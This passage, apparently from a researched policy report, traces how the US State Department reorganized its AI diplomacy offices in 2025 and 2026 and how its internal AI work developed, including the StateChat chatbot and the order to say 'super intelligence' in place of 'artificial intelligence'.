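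The bureau had no power to resolve the first complaint, because binding rules would need a law for American companies and a treaty for foreign governments. Still, Wells was right that a company with little interest in human rights had no new reason to follow the advice. The second complaint is fair, because the bureau often told organizations to measure a problem without explaining how.

Before the Profile was finished, Castro made a different criticism in *State Department Risks Overlooking Potential of AI For Human Rights*. He warned that officials would concentrate on misuse and forget the harm of not using AI, citing software that finds signs of forced labor in satellite images. He also noted that under the NIST framework, organizations are supposed to weigh benefits as well as harms.

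The final text only partly addressed Castro's concern. The bureau told organizations to consider whether a system brings a net benefit and to maximize its benefits where possible, and it mentioned AI that identifies signs of forced labor. But the document's long central table lists only risks, and there is no matching table of opportunities.

### After January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025. The Profile is now in the State Department's archive, under a banner warning that its content "is NOT UPDATED" and that its links may not work.

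The archive holds material that the department put online between January 20, 2021, and January 20, 2025, so the Profile's move there does not show that anyone had reviewed and rejected it. The revocation did not release any company or foreign government from a duty, because the Profile had never created one. An organization can still follow the Profile, and the NIST framework it is based on is older than Biden's order.

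In practice, the Profile lost its official backing. The presidential instruction behind it was gone, and the department was no longer updating the page. Voluntary guidance depends heavily on such support because diplomats have to persuade people to use it.

### The link to the Center for Analytics

The NIST framework is the clearest documented link between the Profile and the department's internal AI work, because the Center for Analytics' testing team also worked from it. The cyber bureau was therefore recommending to outsiders a method that colleagues in the department used.

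There is no evidence that the Center used the Profile. The bureau suggested in it that government agencies publish policies on protecting human rights in their own AI work, and said in a note that the Profile was meant to complement OMB's March 2024 memo. But the main text does not mention the Center or present the department's own AI systems as examples.

The Center and the Profile called for similar safeguards, but that does not show that the Center borrowed from the Profile either. Both called for impact assessments and independent reviewers, for example, which OMB's memo had required four months before the Profile came out.

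The two offices differed most in their power to enforce their advice. Graviss could order a State Department bureau to stop using a rights-impacting tool that did not meet the rules, but American diplomats could only try to persuade a foreign immigration agency to stop using a translation tool that the cyber bureau considered dangerous.

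## The reorganization of both sides, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, the State Department divided AI diplomacy among several offices and dismissed some of the people who had worked on it. The Center for Analytics lost its director and moved into a larger bureau, but its work grew. By June 2026, more than 62,000 people were using the chatbot it had built.

### Rubio's plan

Nathaniel Fick left the cyber bureau in January 2025, and Jennifer Bachus, a career diplomat, became its acting head. On April 22, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a plan to close 132 of the department's offices and cut its domestic staff by about 15 percent. The plan also moved the cyber bureau from the deputy secretary's office to that of the under secretary for economic growth, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg*.

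Senator Angus King of Maine, who had co-chaired the commission that first recommended creating the bureau, said that splitting up its work to focus mainly on economics would "contradict the clear statutory language authored by Congress" and make Americans less secure. The law allowed such a move if the secretary first consulted Congress, but it is unclear whether Rubio did.

A week after the announcement, the GAO testified to a House subcommittee about the bureau. The GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (2025) credits the bureau with building coalitions against digital threats and organizing talks between several US agencies and partner governments. But the bureau had trouble hiring staff, finding the right expertise and establishing who was responsible for what. Some of the overlap in responsibilities was deliberate, because several federal agencies shared charge of cyber policy.

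The testimony drew on three earlier GAO reports about cyber diplomacy in general, so it did not evaluate Rubio's plan or the bureau's AI work. The GAO noted, however, that the bureau could lose its direct line to the department's leadership, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department*.

### The July dismissals

On July 11, 2025, the department fired between nine and 11 people in the cyber bureau, three people familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. They were among about 1,350 employees the department laid off that month. Five of the bureau's eight specialists in relations with particular countries and regions lost their jobs, including their director. The department also dismissed Liesyl Franz, a veteran cyber diplomat, although she could still appeal, and reassigned Bachus.

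The technology envoy's office lost all five of its civil servants. Some Foreign Service officers, the career diplomats who rotate between posts, stayed without knowing what would happen to them.

The department was also splitting up the cyber bureau. The table shows where its parts were to go, according to Cybersecurity Dive's report that month.

| Part of the cyber bureau | Its work | Destination |
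|---|---|---|
| International Cyberspace Security | Responses to cyberattacks and norms for cyberspace | Bureau of Emerging Threats |
| International Information and Communications Policy | Internet governance, technical standards and the digital economy | Stayed in the cyber bureau |
| Programs team | Foreign aid for cybersecurity | Stayed in the cyber bureau |
| Strategy and communications team | Planning and public messaging | Staff of the under secretary for economic growth |
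| Digital Freedom | Human rights and internet freedom | Effectively closed, with many staff going to the under secretary for public diplomacy |

The cyber bureau therefore remained, but without its main security team or its human rights office. It had published the Human Rights Profile a year earlier.

### Duplication or turf wars?

A State Department spokesperson said many of the offices the department was closing "had served an outdated purpose", had strayed from their original purpose or duplicated other work. The spokesperson was defending the whole reorganization and gave Cybersecurity Dive no example from the cyber bureau.

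The duplication argument is stronger for the technology envoy's office, whose AI work overlapped with the cyber bureau's. It is hard to apply to the cyber bureau, which was meant to bring scattered teams together.

Chris Painter, the top US cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, called the split "a recipe for turf wars and uncoordinated and ineffective policy". He objected most to separating the security team from the digital policy team, because their subjects depend on each other. For example, if a foreign government asks which American AI models it can safely use in its power grid, the answer involves both technical standards and cyberattacks. Those subjects now belong to offices under different under secretaries.

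Painter's warning of disputes was a prediction, but the GAO's findings give it some support, because the cyber bureau had struggled to define roles even when all these teams worked together.

### The Bureau of Emerging Threats

The department formally launched the Bureau of Emerging Threats in March 2026, almost a year after Rubio announced it. The bureau deals with cyberattacks, the use of weapons in space and the misuse of technologies such as AI and quantum computing. Officials named Iran, China, Russia, North Korea and foreign terrorist groups as its main concerns, according to ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*.

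Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026) lists its five offices:

- Office of Cybersecurity
- Office of Critical Infrastructure Security
- Office of Disruptive Technology
- Office of Space Security
- Office of Threat Assessment

The Office of Disruptive Technology probably handles AI for the most part, since the department's spokesperson gave AI and quantum computing as his examples of disruptive technology. Anny Vu, a career diplomat who had recently run the US embassy in Beijing as chargé d'affaires, heads the bureau, according to JNS's *US State Department launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*.

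Vu reports to Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control and international security. Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* says the department had not disclosed the bureau's budget or staffing. Without those figures, it is hard to judge whether the bureau has replaced the expertise the department lost in July 2025.

Schwartz and Wier (2025), two former deputy assistant secretaries of state, made the best case for the new bureau in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration’s Plans*. They criticized the planned staff cuts but welcomed the changes under DiNanno's office. They argued that dealing with the security risks of AI necessarily involves the other bureaus there, so it made sense to put the work beside them. Rubio also planned to merge the arms control bureau, which had led work on the Political Declaration, with the nonproliferation bureau.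 Schwartz and Wier thought funding and staff would matter much more than this merger.

The argument is convincing for hostile uses of AI, but less so for diplomacy about trade in AI or how companies develop it, which the department has mostly handled elsewhere.

### Helberg and Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, is now responsible for much of that economic diplomacy. His post appears to be the economic growth post that took over the cyber bureau, with a shorter title. Helberg leads Pax Silica, an American initiative to keep China out of AI supply chains, which include minerals and computer chips. *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (Seth, 2026) reports that 22 other countries and the European Union had signed up by July 2026.

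Fick had mostly asked other countries to agree on how AI developers should behave, as in the G7 code, while Helberg is mainly concerned with whose technology those countries use. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that too many international efforts had produced burdensome regulations and vague "codes of conduct". It also asked the State and Commerce departments to work with industry on AI export packages for allies. According to MeriTalk's *Klein U.S. Pushing Performance-Based AI Regulations Abroad*, these would combine hardware, models, software, applications and standards.

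Helberg has not ruled out cooperation on safety. In June 2026 he said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but was discussing joint work on "real-world harms" such as cyberattacks and deepfakes. He added that the administration had not decided what to do, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

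That same month, the Commerce Department made his job harder by barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from the American company Anthropic, on unspecified national security grounds. Access returned three weeks later. Helberg told Seth that the government had wanted to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in the United States and allied countries.

Even if that was a good reason for the three-week ban, the ban gave other countries cause to hesitate before depending on American AI and made fears of an American "kill switch" harder to dismiss. In July, Rubio sent diplomats around the world talking points for rebutting those fears, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*.

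### Who leads on AI now?

No single State Department official appears to be in charge of AI diplomacy. Helberg, the most prominent, speaks publicly about the administration's approach to AI rules, runs Pax Silica and apparently oversees what is left of the cyber bureau. Vu's bureau handles hostile uses of AI, and the Bureau of International Organization Affairs handles AI at the UN.

The technology envoy's post has probably lapsed. Schwartz and Wier expected the Bureau of Emerging Threats to build on it, and there is no sign that Rubio appointed a new envoy, though there is also no clear record that he abolished the post. Antony Blinken created the office on his own initiative, so Rubio could have let it lapse without asking Congress to change a law.

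### The Center moves to the technology bureau

The Center for Analytics also moved from the Office of Management Strategy and Solutions to the Bureau of Diplomatic Technology. The exact date is unclear, but the move had happened by July 2026, when the department published its *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026). The Center remained on the management side because the technology bureau also reports to the Under Secretary for Management.

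Graviss left in February 2025, according to a later update to *U.S. Department of State Unveils Groundbreaking AI Strategy* (Werner, 2023). Amy Ritualo was acting Chief Data and AI Officer in July 2026 and was still acting in August, when *State Department Shares GenAI Playbook to Guide Federal AI Adoption* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported on the department's generative AI playbook.

There was a good practical case for the move because, unlike in the cyber bureau, there was clear overlap to remove. In May 2025 the technology bureau already had a unit that set data management standards and maintained the department's data catalog, according to the State Department's *Bureau of Diplomatic Technology* (2025). The Center also made data policy, and the U.S. Digital Corps' *Breaking down data silos by launching the State Enterprise Data Catalog* describes how a Corps fellow led the catalog's launch.

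But the move may have weakened a safeguard. Unless the department has changed its 2024 rules, a single bureau, under Chief Information Officer Kelly Fletcher, now gives both of the approvals that an AI product needs and supplies both chairs of the steering committee. Some checks still come from outside that bureau. For example, a team from the Bureau of Diplomatic Security helped test the department's chatbot for weaknesses.

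### The 2025 data and AI strategy

On September 30, 2025, the department released a combined data and AI strategy, which replaced the 2023 AI strategy. Seldon's *State Department Releases 2026 AI Plan to Advance American First Foreign Policy* describes it as a three-year plan with two goals, each with four objectives. The first goal is to "Pioneer Cutting-Edge Statecraft for 21st Century Challenges", and the second is to speed up the adoption of technology.

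The department planned to introduce AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, for administrative work, crisis response and the oversight of foreign aid. It also planned to use AI on classified networks and give employees simple tools for building their own applications. A new investment group would keep offices from paying twice for the same thing, and a registry would record the risks of AI systems, according to MeriTalk.

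In both Seldon's and MeriTalk's accounts, "cutting-edge statecraft" refers to diplomats using AI in their work, not to diplomacy about AI. Neither account mentions a role for the Center in negotiations with other governments. A 2026 State Department job notice for a technical leader at the Center likewise lists only internal duties, such as building AI products and briefing the department's senior leaders.

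The strategy shared a political aim with Helberg's diplomacy. Rubio introduced it by calling victory in the "AI Race" nonnegotiable. Fick and Graviss had connected their work in 2023 by talking about leading by example, but by 2025 the connection was competition with other countries.

### StateChat

The Center's best-known product is StateChat, the department's first generative AI chatbot. Employees can use it with sensitive but unclassified information. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the federal government, invested $18.2 million in the department's generative AI program, including infrastructure, rules and training. StateChat can help diplomats with their writing. The department produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*.

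The chatbot had more than 45,000 users in the fall of 2025, according to the new strategy, as cited in *State Department Unveils Enterprise Data and AI Strategy to Transform U.S. Diplomacy* (Werner, 2025). By June 2026 it had more than 62,000 users, and staff at 98 percent of US diplomatic posts had adopted it, MeriTalk reported. The department employs about 80,000 people.

The department had trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI over two years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* (October 2026). If this figure and the number of StateChat users both count individuals, at least 7,000 people have used StateChat without this training.

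The claims about time saved are harder to accept. According to the fund, users reported saving an average of two hours a week, which would come to 124,000 hours a week for all 62,000 users. But the fund counted only 20,000 hours a week across the chatbot's top uses, and its projection of nearly 2 million hours for 2026 works out to about 38,000 a week. Perhaps many people with access rarely use the chatbot, or the two-hour average came from its most enthusiastic users. The estimates also depend on users' own judgments of how much time they saved, and they do not measure whether the work improved.

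Some uses go beyond drafting and research. In June 2025 the department told staff that it would use its chatbot, StateChat, to help choose members of the panels that review Foreign Service officers for promotion, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025). The panel members would still judge the officers, but a biased choice of members could affect officers' careers.

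National politics has also affected StateChat, one of the department's internal tools. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department then switched StateChat from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*. A few months after the department lost access to Claude on the president's order, American diplomats had to reassure other countries about a "kill switch".

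In its July 2026 playbook, the department shared its experience with StateChat. The playbook described how the Center had tested ideas in small pilots, including one that translated and extracted data from more than 115,000 documents. The systems behind StateChat also supported more than 120 projects by other developers, including tools for handling crises. The department wrote the playbook for other US government agencies, although the material could also have been used to lead by example abroad.

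### "Super intelligence"

On September 22, 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US government would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The same day, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs, told its staff to make the change in all documents and positions. American representatives used the new term at the UN Security Council the next day, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026).

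In October the department sent a cable extending the instruction to all its staff. The order covers emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but exempts legal language and historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). It therefore applies to both the Center's staff and the diplomats who work for Helberg and Vu.

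The exceptions could leave the department with inconsistent titles. Ritualo's title of Chief Data and AI Officer would seem to need changing, but the law would still require the department to have a Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer. The new term could also cause confusion for diplomats. Researchers already use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, so a foreign government might reasonably ask whether an American proposal about "super intelligence" covers an ordinary chatbot.
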